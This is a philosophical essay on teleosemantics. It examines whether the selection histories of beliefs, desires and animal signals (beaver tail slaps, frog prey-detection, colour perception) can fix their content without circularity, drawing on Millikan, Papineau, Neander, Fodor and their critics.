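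Jerry Fodor, a critic of teleosemantics, suspected that its defenders cheat when they say what a desire is for. Kingsbury reports his suggestion that anyone who gives the desire to be rich the function of making people rich has "sneaked a look" at what the desire is about. She replies that this confuses how we discover a function with what makes it the function. We usually guess a desire's function by considering what the person wants, but its function is whatever result selection favoured it for. I think her reply answers the charge of circularity, though it assumes that history favoured one result over the others in the same chain, such as drinking the coffee and being awake afterwards.

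### Other ways to say what a desire is for

A defender of success semantics might try to explain satisfaction independently without appealing to selection. Bertrand Russell suggested that a desire is satisfied by whatever makes it go away. This fits thirst, but Papineau points out that eating salted peanuts makes people want more of them, and that failing to get something can also end the desire for it, as with the fox and the sour grapes.

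Fred Dretske's work suggests using reinforcement instead. On this proposal, if a desire leads to behaviour with a certain result, and the person is then more likely to behave that way when the desire next arises, the desire was for that result. Papineau objects that years of buying chocolate at the corner shop have not given him any desire to visit the shop for its own sake. This objection is weaker than the one about peanuts, because the proposal requires only that he be readier to go to the shop when he next wants chocolate, and he may well be. His better objection is that people can choose a means by working out that it will succeed, so getting what they want need not reinforce anything.

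### The burst pipe and the railway tracks

Kingsbury uses an example to show that a false belief can lead to success. Anna wrongly believes that it will rain, so she takes her umbrella. A water pipe bursts as she walks past, and the umbrella keeps her dry. Her belief therefore led her to satisfy her desire to stay dry. If a belief is true whenever acting on it satisfies a desire, Anna's belief would count as true even though no rain fell.

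Papineau's definition does not have this consequence, because it concerns types of belief, not single occasions. The condition that makes a belief true must guarantee success whenever someone acts on a belief of that type, and a burst pipe will not water Anna's tomatoes every time. In 2016 he added a comparison with camouflage. An insect's colouring might delight a child whose laughter frightens off a bird. The insect survives, but its colouring has not hidden it, which is what the colouring was selected to do.

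The comparison works only if we can say how the belief was supposed to help without assuming that it was about rain. We can do this by looking at the history of beliefs of this type, which have mostly helped people by fitting their behaviour to rain, and almost never because of burst pipes. Millikan excludes freak successes from her Normal explanations for the same reason.

A true belief can also lead to failure. If it rains as Anna expected and the wind turns her umbrella inside out, she gets wet. Papineau can attribute the failure to a different belief, her false belief that the umbrella would keep her dry. This reply is harder to apply to Kingsbury's example of someone tied to railway tracks with a train approaching. She may have every relevant true belief about her situation, and no false ones, and still not get what she wants.

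Papineau's chapter supports a reply. Under his definition, actions based on true beliefs succeed, and a prisoner who knows that nothing will help has no such action to take. If she pulls at the ropes because she is certain they will give way, and they hold, her belief about the ropes was false. If she pulls without much hope, she is acting under uncertainty, and Papineau applies his definition only to full beliefs and to decisions made without uncertainty. Her belief that a train is coming still has a truth condition, because other people with beliefs of that type can step off the track.

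This answers the objection, but truth now guarantees success only for people who are certain, reason validly and have no false belief that bears on what they are doing. Few real actions meet these conditions. A definition may rest on unusual cases, but selection depends on what people actually did, including when they were uncertain or mistaken. Millikan's looser connection between truth and success fits such a history more easily. As Kingsbury explains, Millikan treats truth as a Normal condition for a belief's helping to satisfy desires, so it has to figure in the explanation of how such beliefs usually helped. It need not be necessary or sufficient for success on any particular occasion.

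### Useful false beliefs

Selection might also favour a belief for an effect that does not require it to be true. Suppose people tend to believe before a battle that they will not be hurt, because those who believed it fought without flinching and did better. The belief would then serve a biological purpose even when the believer is about to be hurt. It seems to follow that the belief could be true even if the believer is hurt, which is absurd.

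Papineau replies that such a belief has two purposes. Its special purpose is to prevent flinching. Its normal purpose, like that of every other belief, is to help satisfy desires, and only the normal purpose determines its truth condition. He imagines Cuthbert Coward, who would much rather stay unhurt than win. Cuthbert is persuaded that he is safe, so he fights and is wounded. The belief has served its special purpose, but Cuthbert has not got what he wanted. He would have got it only if the belief had been true.

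Evolution can make these purposes diverge because people do not aim directly at leaving descendants. They want warmth, sex and chocolate, which correlated fairly well with reproductive success in the past and were easier to pursue. Kingsbury thinks Papineau's answers to problems like this one look ad hoc. But Papineau has a reason to single out the normal purpose, because it belongs to the general system by which beliefs guide action.

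Some beliefs never guide action, such as beliefs about the remote past. Papineau identifies their truth conditions with what would guarantee success if someone did act on them. For a belief that nobody could act on successfully, such as the belief that all one's actions will fail, he appeals to the concepts that make it up. Concepts like *action* and *failure* get their meaning from their contribution to other beliefs that do guide action. He leaves open whether the definition extends to mathematics, from which Kripke's sceptic takes his first example.

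### Where Papineau and Millikan differ

Papineau takes his views to be consistent with Millikan's. In *Is Representation Rife?* he says their starting points differ because he set out to understand beliefs and desires, while she was always interested in the full range of biological possibilities. Her account begins with any device that uses a sign, so it applies directly to a bee that follows a dance, whether or not the bee has desires. His account begins with desires, which set the ends, and then assigns truth conditions to the beliefs that serve those ends. In the same paper he doubted whether it was appropriate to speak of representation in simpler systems that lack this structure.

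By 2016 Papineau had moved closer to Millikan's view. He used her distinction between producers and consumers to explain the alarm calls of vervet monkeys, much as she explains the beaver's slap. On this version of his account, a desire is one kind of consumer among others.

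## Whether selection history escapes the circularity

On Millikan's account and on Papineau's, a beaver's tail slap or Anna's belief about rain has a correctness condition because of what signs like it did for earlier beavers and earlier people. Both philosophers hold that this explains correctness without assuming it. In Millikan's terms, the argument is:

1. A consumer's function is whatever earlier consumers of its type did that helped to keep the type in existence. A theorist can describe this history without semantic terms.
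2. The Normal conditions for the function are the circumstances that an explanation of its past successful performance must mention. This explanation needs no semantic terms either.
3. The correctness condition of a representation is one of these Normal conditions, and a theorist can tell which one without using semantic terms.
4. So a theorist can specify the correctness condition of a representation without semantic terms.

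The conclusion follows from the premises. But as Jared Warren's proposal showed, it is not enough to state the conditions in terms that don't presuppose correct representation. Millikan must also explain why her conditions set the standard of correctness.

### Functions and explanations without semantic terms

The words "function" and "selected" can suggest a designer with something in mind, and many artefacts do get their functions this way. A computer's trackpad has the function of moving the cursor because its designers intended it to. Intentions already have content, so a theory of content that relied on functions of this kind would be circular, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out. Millikan's definition avoids this problem for hearts and for the mechanisms that make beavers dive, because a theorist can replace "function" with a statement about what earlier items did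 and how this led to later copies. "Successful" performance is just performance that contributed to survival or copying.

Words are less straightforward. Speakers keep copying a word partly because other people understand it, so the word's history includes episodes of understanding. Millikan can avoid circularity by starting with mechanisms that natural selection produced, then explaining what thoughts represent by their history, and only then turning to words. Explanations of learning can also be circular. A theorist who says that a pigeon keeps pressing a bar because pressing satisfied its desire for food has already assumed that the desire has content. She can avoid this by saying that pressing brought food and that this made further pressing more likely.

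The premise about Normal conditions relies on explanation. People choose which explanations to give, and if their choices decided which conditions were Normal, Millikan's account would have the fault she finds in Cummins's definition of function. Millikan offers no theory of explanation, but she relies on the modest principle that a detail is not part of an explanation if we can drop it without weakening the link between the explanation and what it explains. Her coat keeps her warm because it has a fur lining, so its red color is not part of the explanation. The principle assumes that some properties are more natural than others, which matters most for learned concepts. The causes of the beavers' escapes do not depend on whether anyone asks about them.

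### Fodor's optimal conditions

Jerry Fodor, later a critic of teleosemantics, once used evolution in a way that looks similar. He wanted to know what makes a symbol in someone's mind a symbol for cats, given that other animals sometimes cause it too. According to *Covariance II*, a chapter on his theory of mental representation, he briefly favoured the view that the symbol stands for cats if cats would reliably cause it in optimal conditions. Conditions were optimal when belief-forming mechanisms worked as they were naturally selected to, and Fodor supposed that people in such conditions would believe only what was true. He later abandoned the proposal.

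This is a dispositional account that describes optimal conditions in biological terms, and Boghossian's objection applies to it. Suppose Neil judges that a currawong is a magpie because the Pope, whom he trusts, has declared it one. Neil's mechanisms may be working properly, since they evolved partly to draw conclusions from what he already believes, and they have done so here. Proper functioning therefore does not rule out the error, and Fodor would have to add to the optimal conditions that Neil has no misleading beliefs about magpies.

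*Covariance II* reaches the same difficulty by asking when a cat has a fair chance of causing the thought of a cat. On the standard computational theory of the mind, it does only if the person is paying attention and draws the right inferences from the right knowledge. A theorist who includes these requirements in the conditions has assumed what she set out to explain. Dretske's 1981 analysis of the information a signal carries had a similar problem. It mentioned background knowledge, so, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, he had to modify it before it could support his theory of content.

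Fodor replied in 1987 that a theorist need not describe the inferences. It is enough that some mechanism reliably connects cats with the symbol, and we can state this without semantic terms. *Covariance II* objects that avoiding semantic terms is far too easy. We could pick an occasion on which a cat did cause the symbol, call whatever mechanism was responsible M, and define the right conditions as those resembling that occasion. This definition would not explain why the occasion matters. Similarly, someone could define caloric, once thought to be the substance of heat, as the stuff that increases in a pan of water on a lit stove, but this would identify caloric without explaining what it is.

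Millikan also refers to past occasions, so she needs to answer this complaint. She replies that she chooses those occasions because they help explain why such consumers still exist, not because the representation was right on them. The Normal explanation describes how each condition contributed. For example, diving helped beavers when there was danger to escape from.

### Background beliefs

Fodor meant to work out what a symbol stands for from what would cause it in optimal conditions, so he needed people to judge correctly in those conditions. Millikan does not claim that they do. She holds that even normal, healthy biological devices are fallible, because their performance depends on circumstances outside them. In *Ruth Garrett Millikan*, a 1994 review of her essays, Chemero notes that healthy people in favourable surroundings may therefore still acquire many false beliefs.

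She doesn't need the claim because she distinguishes truth from evidence. A speaker has the purpose of following a truth rule, such as saying "It is snowing in Atlanta" only if it is snowing in Atlanta. The speaker also follows rules about what to say given what she can see, hear and remember. These rules are a fairly reliable means of following the truth rule, much as the male hoverfly's rule about images on his retina is a means of catching females.

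People can therefore share a truth rule while relying on different evidence. Male houseflies also have the purpose of catching females, but they do it by tracking them. One person can map a city by walking around it with a yardstick and another by using aerial photographs. Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind, must have relied on different evidence from most speakers of English, but that does not mean she spoke a different language.

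If Millikan is right, Neil's opinion of the Pope affects how he arrives at judgements about magpies, but not what those judgements must match to be true. The endless list of misleading beliefs is not a problem for her, because she does not have to exclude them all. Neither does Papineau, although Boghossian named him as a target, at least if he defines a belief's truth condition as whatever guarantees the success of actions based on it.

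Millikan can leave the list of conditions under which Neil would judge correctly unfinished, because her account of content does not depend on it. A critic could try to reconstruct Fodor's conditions from her theory, since Neil's belief-forming mechanisms have Normal conditions too, presumably including the absence of look-alikes and misinformed popes. If all of these held and Neil were healthy, he would judge correctly. But to list them, we would first have to know what his judgements are supposed to match, and Millikan works that out from what their consumers need.

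Background beliefs still cause the theorist some trouble, because they influence both how people form a belief and what they do with it. Someone who thinks there is a magpie in front of her may photograph it, chase it off the strawberries or, if she is superstitious, salute it. To explain how such beliefs helped people in the past, the theorist has to mention the other beliefs and desires they combined with, without identifying those by their content. The difficulty does not arise for a beaver that dives whenever it hears a slap. Papineau handled the human case by assigning truth conditions to all of a person's beliefs at once, and Millikan's mapping rules likewise apply to whole systems of representations.

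This difficulty is smaller than the one that defeated Fodor's proposal. A dispositional account has to exclude every set of beliefs that could mislead Neil, so its list of exclusions never ends. A historical account has to explain only what actually happened, and only a finite number of people have ever acted on beliefs about magpies, although nobody could write out their history in practice. Nobody has yet proved that such a history supports just one assignment of contents to the whole set of beliefs.

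### Air, gravity and the depth of the water

The beavers' escapes depended on air and gravity as well as danger, so the third premise is true only if a theorist can choose among these Normal conditions without relying on what the slap means. Millikan's mapping rule excludes air and gravity, as does the requirement that the condition be specific to the slap.

Water depth is a harder case than air because it varies from place to place, as danger does, and a beaver needs deep enough water to dive. But the water where beavers live is Normally just as deep when no beaver has slapped it, so the requirement excludes depth as well.

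What a sign does for its consumer gives us a reason to require that the correctness condition be specific to the sign, so we need not have designed the test to give a result we already knew, that slaps mean danger. Beavers that respond to slaps do better than beavers that dive at random would, because they dive when there is danger and go on feeding when there is not. Air cannot explain this advantage, since it is present in both cases. The specific condition, danger, explains why having a consumer that responds to a sign was an advantage at all, and this explanation does not mention meaning.

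According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Millikan seems to prefer the kind of answer she gave about infected flies. Here, that answer would be that the mechanism producing the slap is not sensitive to the air supply. It also avoids semantic terms, but neither answer settles whether the slap represents danger or, more narrowly, a predator.

### Useful false beliefs

Useful false beliefs, such as the belief before a battle that one will not be hurt, would have been a serious problem for Fodor's early proposal. If people evolved to form this belief whenever a battle was near, then an approaching battle would reliably cause it when their mechanisms worked as they evolved to. On that proposal, the belief would therefore mean that a battle was coming, and it would be true.

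Millikan's account leads to a similar answer to Papineau's by a different route. If a brain state occurred only before battles and persisted only because it stopped people from flinching, an explanation of how it did this would not mention safety. The state would therefore not represent safety and would be more like a dose of adrenaline, so the soldiers would have no false belief.

For the soldiers to believe falsely that they are safe, their state must belong to a type that has uses outside battle. The same type of belief might also have led people to cross a frozen river or sleep in a strange place, where it mostly helped those who really were safe. These uses give the belief its content, which it keeps when people form it before a battle. On this account, a belief can be useful despite being false only if beliefs of its type have often helped by being true. There is no exact threshold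 for how often, but if most of the benefit had come from battles, it would be unclear whether the belief was about safety at all.

Fulfilling a biological purpose can also harm an animal. In Millikan's example, a male hoverfly follows his rule for turning and darts after a bird, which notices him and eats him. Following the rule was still one of his purposes, because it had helped his ancestors. Millikan can likewise allow that a true belief may harm the person who holds it, since what matters is how earlier beliefs of that type helped.

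### Responding to the world and being true of it

The philosophers Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin accept much of this account but deny that it explains truth. In books published in 2013 and 2017, they grant that selection can explain why an animal's inner states respond to features of the world and guide its behaviour. But they argue that the function of such a state may be only to guide responses, not to present things as being a certain way. Only a state with the second function could be true or false. They call the problem of explaining such states in natural-scientific terms the "hard problem of content".

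Mann and Pain (2021) reply in *Teleosemantics and the hard problem of content* that this objection is aimed at theories that add functions to natural correlations. The number of a tree's rings correlates with its age, but no tree can misrepresent its age. It is not obvious that giving something the function of correlating with the world would make misrepresentation possible.

In Millikan's theory, the joint evolution of a signal's producer and consumer determines what the signal is supposed to correspond to, and a particular signal can fail to correspond to it. If a frog's visual system produces its fly signal when only a shadow is passing, the mismatch explains why the frog's tongue catches nothing. If the system misfires just as a fly goes past, the signal is correct by accident, which explains why the frog happens to catch the fly.

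Hutto and Myin accept that proper functions supply a standard for the frog's states, so Mann and Pain suspect that this part of the dispute may be only about words. They make a related complaint about Michael Rescorla, who doubts that a selected correspondence is enough for truth conditions and puts the burden of proof on anyone who thinks it is. He does not specify what else is needed, so it is hard to see how anyone could meet that burden.

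John Haugeland argued in 1998 that biology can count an individual animal as abnormal but cannot count a whole species as mistaken. He imagined birds that live among butterflies, most of which are safe to eat. The poisonous ones are mostly yellow, and the birds have evolved to avoid yellow butterflies. Every bird also avoids butterflies with a certain pattern of red and green stripes, although these are generally edible. Haugeland denied that the birds mistake the stripes for yellow, because their detector normally responds to both.

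Millikan can agree with Haugeland about yellow. The aversion helped earlier birds because it kept them from eating poison, so on her account the detector's signal represents poison. Every bird that avoids an edible striped butterfly therefore misrepresents it, even though the whole species does the same. Haugeland also thought that genuine representation requires a commitment to treating objects as things that persist and change in consistent ways. Mann and Pain reply that he never rules out that such a commitment depends on proper functions.

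Hutto and Myin also demand that a theory of content explain how the same thing can be represented in different ways. Someone may believe that the evening star is bright without believing that the morning star is, though both are Venus. They argue that a history of selection involves only the thing itself, not any particular way of representing it. Mann and Pain answer that truth conditions do not require ways of representing, and that Millikan explains such pairs of beliefs without them. They separate the two issues convincingly for simple signals, since a beaver's slap can be wrong about whether there is danger without representing it in any particular way. If Millikan's explanation of the beliefs about Venus failed, her theory would be incomplete but not circular.

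### Selection as a statistical summary

Millikan is making a causal claim when she says that hearts exist because earlier hearts pumped blood. Some philosophers of biology deny that natural selection is a cause. On the statistical reading that Denis Walsh and others developed in 2002, all the causes operate in the lives of individual organisms. The fitness of a trait is an average over the organisms that have it, and "natural selection" describes how a population changes as a result of differences between such averages. Similarly, the average age in a town may fall because young families move in, but the fall in the average does not cause anyone to move.

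*Evolutionary Causation and Teleosemantics* (2023) argues that, if this reading is correct, selection history cannot do what teleosemantics requires, because a function is supposed to help explain causally why a trait exists, and a statistical summary does not supply a cause. To the objection that a selected function need not be typical, since most sperm never perform theirs, the essay replies that functions would still lack the causal basis that a standard for representations needs. It proposes finding that basis in organisms themselves, which regulate their own development and behaviour in order to survive and reproduce.

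The argument threatens theories that treat selection as a force acting on whole populations, as Elliott Sober's does. Millikan's definition doesn't need such a force. The essay illustrates Sober's view with a salt shaker containing thin white grains and thick pink ones, where only the thin ones fall through the holes. Each grain that falls does so because it is thin, whether or not we also say a force sorts the grains. Similarly, particular hearts kept particular animals alive by pumping blood, and some of those animals had young. A long enough account of their lives would explain causally why there are hearts today, and "selected for pumping" can abbreviate that account.

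This reply leaves a difficulty, since Millikan also requires, to avoid giving functions to clouds, that a lineage survive because of a correlation between a trait and its effect, and a correlation is a fact about a group. She would have to say that the correlation determines which causal histories give rise to functions but is not a further cause. Her explanation of why traits exist would then be less ambitious, but her account would not become circular, because we can describe both the averages and the individual lives behind them without semantic terms.

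### Kripke's "should"

Kripke thought that the meaning of "+" bears on what Jones should answer, not just what she will answer. Boghossian therefore requires a theory both to assign the right meanings and to show that its chosen conditions deserve to be called correctness conditions, which we would be "inherently motivated to satisfy". Functions do not seem to motivate anyone in this way. For example, the function of sperm is to reach an ovum, but a man who does not want children has no reason to help them do it.

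Defenders of teleosemantics may all accept this, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. They regard the standards that functions set as descriptive. When we say that a diseased heart is malfunctioning, we compare it with what hearts were selected for, and nothing follows about what anyone ought to do unless we add a further premise. This also protects them from the charge of deriving an "ought" from an "is", which goes back to David Hume.

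Kripke's wording suggests that the further premise might be an intention. Boghossian quotes him as writing that he should answer 125 if he intends to accord with his past meaning of "+". The past meaning determines which answer accords with it, and the intention supplies the reason to give that answer, so selection history has to explain only the meaning.

Millikan similarly compares speaking falsely to disturbing the other sticks in jackstraws, where players try to lift one stick at a time without moving the rest. Learning the rules better would not help a clumsy player, because she already knows what she is trying to do. A sincere speaker is likewise trying to say something true, so when she says something false, she fails by her own standard.

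This explains why false statements matter to speakers by appealing to their intentions, which Millikan holds are biological purposes too. She therefore needs to explain why some of a person's biological purposes are the person's own aims and others, like those of his sperm, are not. Her general claim is that the mechanisms of belief and desire evolved to form intentions and carry them out. That gives some reason to treat the purposes of these mechanisms as the person's own, but it does not settle exactly which biological purposes count as the person's aims. The same question arose about what Pietroski's kimu want.

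If meaning addition by "+" placed Jones under an obligation regardless of what she wanted, selection history could not explain that obligation. But the argument against the dispositional account required only that it be possible to use a word incorrectly. A selected function can make incorrect use possible without giving anyone a reason to avoid it.

### The two forms of the circularity objection

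Millikan's account of simple signals does not covertly rely on a semantic term or a semantic reason. She can describe how earlier beavers escaped danger without mentioning meaning, and she singles out those occasions because they explain why beavers still respond to tail slaps.

Boghossian's version of the objection is that nobody could finish describing the conditions that exclude error. This defeats Fodor's early proposal but does not apply to Millikan's, which does not try to exclude error. Her position is less secure for human beliefs, because selection history has to account for many beliefs and desires together, and nobody has shown that it gives them a single set of contents. If it supports several sets equally well, the account will avoid circularity but fail because it leaves meaning indeterminate.

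## Whether selection history fixes one function rather than several

A single selection history can seem to support several contents, even in an animal with no beliefs or desires. The usual example is a frog, which sits still until something small and dark moves across its view and then shoots out its tongue. In the habitat where frogs evolved, most such things were flies, and frogs that caught them lived to breed. But a healthy frog will also snap at a lead pellet. Whether it has then made a mistake depends on what the signal in its visual system represents. Philosophers have defended three main answers, and they disagree about which snaps are mistakes:

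| What the frog snaps at | If the signal means *food* | If it means *fly* | If it means *small, dark, moving thing* |
|---|---|---|---|
| a fly | correct | correct | correct |
| a small, edible beetle | correct | mistake | correct |
| a lead pellet | mistake | mistake | correct |
| an experimenter's hand | mistake | mistake | mistake |

Healthy frogs leave hands alone, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that frogs with damage to the thalamus, a part of the brain, try to catch them. The pellet case is important because, if the frog's history supports all three contents equally, nothing determines whether a frog with a pellet in its mouth has misrepresented anything, and teleosemantics has not explained error.

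### Three sources of indeterminacy

The flies that frogs ate were both food and small, dark, moving things. Because these properties occurred together, it is hard to say which one frogs evolved to detect.

A causal chain also led from each fly to the frog's tongue. The fly reflected light, the light formed a pattern on the frog's retina, and the pattern triggered the signal. Since the frog detected flies by detecting retinal patterns, selection that favoured detecting flies also favoured detecting the patterns. Fred Dretske raised this difficulty in 1986 with a marine bacterium that needs an oxygen-free environment. Tiny magnets inside it pull it towards magnetic north, which takes it down into sediment with little oxygen. A bar magnet held nearby can lead it upwards to its death. This is a mistake if the magnets' function is to indicate where oxygen is scarce, but they have worked perfectly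 if their function is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field. Philosophers call this the distality problem, because perception seems to represent distal objects in the world rather than their proximal effects on the senses.

A trait can benefit an organism through a series of effects, and each effect has a claim to be the trait's function because each helps explain why the trait spread. Karen Neander illustrates this with a population of antelopes in which selection favoured an altered form of haemoglobin. It increased their uptake of oxygen, which let them move to higher ground, where the summer pasture was richer, so they were healthier and left more young. The benefits of catching a fly also came in stages. The frog caught the fly, swallowed it, absorbed its nutrients and went on to reproduce.

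The last of these difficulties would remain even if the frog's prey had varied more. Suppose one in ten small, dark, moving things had been a floating seed. Frogs would still have evolved to respond to a certain appearance, and thereby to catch insects, feed and reproduce.

### Fodor's argument and the sorting toy

Jerry Fodor pressed the problem of co-occurring properties in 1990. For the sake of argument, he assumed, unrealistically, that in the frog's habitat all flies, and nothing else, were small, dark and moving.

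1. A frog that snapped at every fly would have snapped at every small, dark, moving thing, and at nothing else.
2. So snapping at flies and snapping at small, dark, moving things would have been equally good for frogs.
3. So we can equally well describe the frog's visual system as having the function of detecting flies or the function of detecting small, dark, moving things.
4. If the content of its signal depends on which description we choose, that content is not a natural fact about the frog.

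The usual reply rejects the step from 2 to 3. Selection favours an item *for* a property only if that property helped cause the item's success, and a property can accompany success without causing it. Elliott Sober illustrated the difference in 1984 with a child's toy, a closed tube containing balls of several sizes. The tube has shelves with holes that get smaller from top to bottom, so when a child shakes it, only the smallest balls reach the bottom. All the smallest balls are green, and none of the others are. There is therefore selection *of* green balls, but they reach the bottom because they are small. Repainting a ball would not change how far it falls.

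It mattered that the small, dark things the frog caught were food, because catching specks of dirt would have done it no good. It seems not to have mattered that they were flies, since the frog would have fed just as well if they had been edible beetles. But their appearance did matter, because if the flies had been large and pale, the frog's visual system would not have responded and the frog would have gone hungry.

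The toy therefore answers Fodor's argument but doesn't settle what the frog's signal represents. The colour of the balls had no effect on which ones fell, whereas the insect's appearance triggered the frog's snap and its nutrients fed the frog, so both properties had effects. In *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things*, Artiga also denies that the distinction between selection *for* and selection *of* can solve the indeterminacy problem.

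Fodor sometimes asked instead why the content should not be *fly or pellet*. Artiga, following the philosopher Kim Sterelny, replies that artificial properties of this kind, like grue, are a problem for everyone, not just for theories of content.

### Millikan's answer: food

The tongue mechanism, the consumer of the frog's signal, spread because it fed frogs. It fed them in the Normal way only when there was food where the tongue was aimed. On Millikan's account, the signal is therefore correct if there is frog food there and then, and a frog that snaps at a pellet has made a mistake.

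This also explains why the signal doesn't represent earlier links in the causal chain, such as the retinal pattern. As Artiga explains, Millikan takes it as given that the signal has occurred and asks what else the consumer needed to succeed. The retinal pattern doesn't meet that further need, because it had already contributed by producing the signal and could not feed the frog.

But the frog also needed its prey to be small enough to swallow, free of poison and made of suitable proteins. Millikan can leave gravity out of the content because it was present whether or not the frog snapped. Artiga argues that she cannot exclude these other properties this way, because each was a specific cause of the frog's success. Millikan could perhaps reply that *frog food* already covers them, since something that poisons a frog or will not fit in its mouth is not food for a frog. The content would then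 be about as precise as the word "food", which seems precise enough for a frog's representation of its prey.

Neander and the philosopher Peter Schulte object that Millikan's answer fits badly with the science of vision. According to mainstream theories, a visual system first represents surface features, such as shape and movement, and only then any deeper property that matters for survival. On Millikan's account, the frog's signal might represent that something is food even though the frog has not represented what it looks like.

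### Papineau's change of mind

Papineau explains in his 2016 chapter that he used to think the frog's signal has no single content, because it belongs equally to several nested systems. The smallest catches prey, a larger one gets prey into the stomach, and a still larger one digests it. The signal could therefore represent a flying insect, something to fill the stomach, or a source of nutrients.

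A person's desires would help to settle what her beliefs represent. If Anna wants to catch an insect, her belief about where to reach is true if an insect is there. Frogs seem to have no such desires. Papineau cites physiological research indicating that separate channels of visual information control a frog's snapping, its avoidance of obstacles and its jumps away from looming threats. Damage can remove one of these abilities and leave the others intact. In 1998 he concluded that creatures without beliefs and desires have representations with indeterminate contents.

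How much indeterminacy would harm teleosemantics depends on which contents selection history leaves open. If the only candidates are *flying insect* and *source of nutrients*, a frog that snaps at a pellet has made a mistake either way, because a pellet is neither. If *small, dark, moving thing* is also a candidate, it is indeterminate whether the frog has made a mistake. Bergman, in *Should the teleosemanticist be afraid of semantic indeterminacy?*, argues that teleosemantics could survive real indeterminacy, which he compares to vagueness. The word "bald" is meaningful even though nobody can say exactly how many hairs a man must lose to be bald. The comparison is less reassuring about the pellet. Vague words have clear cases as well as borderline ones, and the pellet is not borderline, since it is clearly small, dark and moving and clearly not food. It would still be indeterminate whether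 the frog was wrong to snap at it.

Papineau has since withdrawn his view that the frog's signal is indeterminate, because he thinks Neander's notion of a specific function removes the problem. To find a component's specific function, we analyse the body into smaller and smaller parts until the component first appears as a single part. Its specific function is the most immediate effect it is supposed to have at that level. The heart's specific function is to pump blood, and it still performs this function when the blood carries no oxygen because the lungs have failed.

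On this view, the specific function of the frog's prey-catching system is to catch flying insects. If the frog catches one but cannot swallow it, some other system has failed. The signal first appears when we analyse the prey-catching system, so its content depends on what that system needs to succeed. The signal is correct if there is a flying insect in the direction of the snap. Similarly, Anna's desire for coffee has fulfilled its function once she has drunk some, even if she stays sleepy.

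This gives Papineau a reason to stop at catching rather than go on to digestion, but it does not determine what kind of thing the frog should catch. A frog that snaps up a pellet has caught something, so Papineau can say it caught the wrong thing only by appealing to the fact that pellets never helped frogs survive. The benefits of eating therefore still affect the content, though only by determining which catches count. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also reports a dispute over whether specific functions fully determine what desires are for.

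### Neander's answer: a small, dark, moving thing

For Neander, a sensory representation gets its content from the system that produces it. A visual system responds to red, in her sense, if red things cause it to go into a certain state. If selection favoured the system partly for doing this, it has the function of responding to red, and the state represents red.

In *Distal Content in Informational Teleosemantics*, Balthazar determines what a system responds to by asking which property of an object makes the difference. Her main example is a toad that eats worms. A passing worm activates a group of cells in the toad's visual system, called T5(2) cells, and this generally leads the toad to try to catch it. A strip of cardboard also activates the cells if it is small, elongated and moving lengthwise, but food without that appearance does not. The worm therefore activates the cells because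 of how it looks and moves, not because it is food.

The frog's visual system is sensitive to small, dark, moving things, not to their nutritional value. Neander argues that selection cannot have favoured the system for a sensitivity it never had. On her view, the signal is therefore correct whenever something small, dark and moving is there, including a pellet. This removes the problem of infected flies, because frogs' eyes never responded to infection. It also fits the order in which vision scientists think a visual system represents things.

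The drawback of Neander's account is that it does not count a healthy frog's snapping at a lead pellet as a mistake, although this is the kind of error that most needed explaining. The account does allow other misrepresentations, as when a frog with a damaged thalamus snaps at a hand, or when the colours around an object make it look red to a healthy person. Papineau thinks Neander was led to this result by assuming that a healthy animal's traits cannot malfunction simply because its surroundings are unhelpful. Neander also offers the theory only for sensory perception. It could not explain thoughts about tomorrow, for example, because tomorrow has never caused such a thought.

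### The kimu and the red flag

Millikan and Neander also disagree about Pietroski's kimu, whose liking for red sunrises keeps them away from the snorf. Millikan accepts that their brain state represents the absence of snorf, but by Neander's rule it represents red, because their visual mechanism responds to red.

As a test, Pietroski imagined someone planting a red flag in a crowd of snorf. The kimu would eagerly join them. A kimu may never have seen a snorf, and might not recognise one in front of it. Pietroski thought it absurd to say that such a creature represents snorf or their absence.

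Millikan supports her reply to Pietroski with the example of a tortoise, which can represent that there is food in a certain direction although it cannot see that anything is nutritious. Carolyn Price defends Millikan by arguing that a desire to avoid snorf is a better reason for climbing a hill than a desire to see red. Price's argument is not convincing, because people climb hills to look at sunrises.

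Papineau gives the best reply. He points out that the story leaves open how the kimu's vision works. Perhaps it is an all-purpose system that could also help them find apples or avoid blood. The state would then have to correspond to red for all these activities to succeed, so it could represent red even on a consumer-based theory. If the state has only ever kept kimu away from snorf, it is less strange to say that it represents safety. The kimu would walk up to the red flag in both cases, so their doing so doesn't show which is true.

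### Distal content

Because Neander looks at what causes a representation, she has to choose among the links of the causal chain. The light reflected from an insect causes the frog's signal just as the insect does, and she accepts that selection favoured responding to both. She therefore adds a condition about means and ends. Put simply, a state R represents C, and not a more proximal cause P, if

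- selection favoured the system for producing R in response to C, and
- it favoured producing R in response to P as a means of responding to C, and not the other way round.

The frog's visual system responds to patterns of light as a means of responding to small, dark, moving things, so its signal represents those things rather than the light. Price and Artiga have questioned whether this condition is consistent with the rest of the theory. Schulte thinks it is consistent but assigns the wrong contents in some cases, possibly including smell.

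Schulte (2018), in *Perceiving the World Outside*, agrees with Neander that perception represents external objects rather than retinal images, but explains this with his own version of her theory. He relies on perceptual constancy, the ability to keep track of an object's size, shape or colour while its effect on the senses changes. As Balthazar explains, an object one centimetre tall can cast an image 2° high on a toad's retina when far away and 32° high when close, and the toad's T5(2) cells respond to it at both distances. The object was present every time the cells responded to it, but no single retinal pattern was, so the cells represent the object.

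In an article forthcoming in *The British Journal for the Philosophy of Science*, Balthazar argues that this does not solve the problem. His first point, which he regards as minor, concerns an imaginary species whose ancestors had a mechanism for tracking colour but always lived in the same light. Each colour therefore always sent the same light to their eyes, and the mechanism never had any variation to correct for. On every occasion that mattered for selection, the colour and a particular pattern of light were present together, so the theory could not determine which of them the animals represent.

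His main objection concerns species whose surroundings do vary. A visual system has to work out the colour of a surface from the light that reaches the eye, which depends on three quantities:

light reaching the eye = light falling on the surface × proportion reflected × proportion that passes through the air

In perfectly clear air, a white surface that reflects 90 per cent of the light sends 18 units to the eye when 20 units fall on it. A grey surface that reflects 18 per cent sends the same amount when 100 units fall on it. Yet we can often see that one surface is white and the other grey. Schulte's theory requires that no proximal stimulation was always present when animals successfully perceived a given colour. Balthazar argues from details of the perception and chemistry of colour that there was one, and that Schulte's theory therefore leaves the content of colour experience indeterminate.

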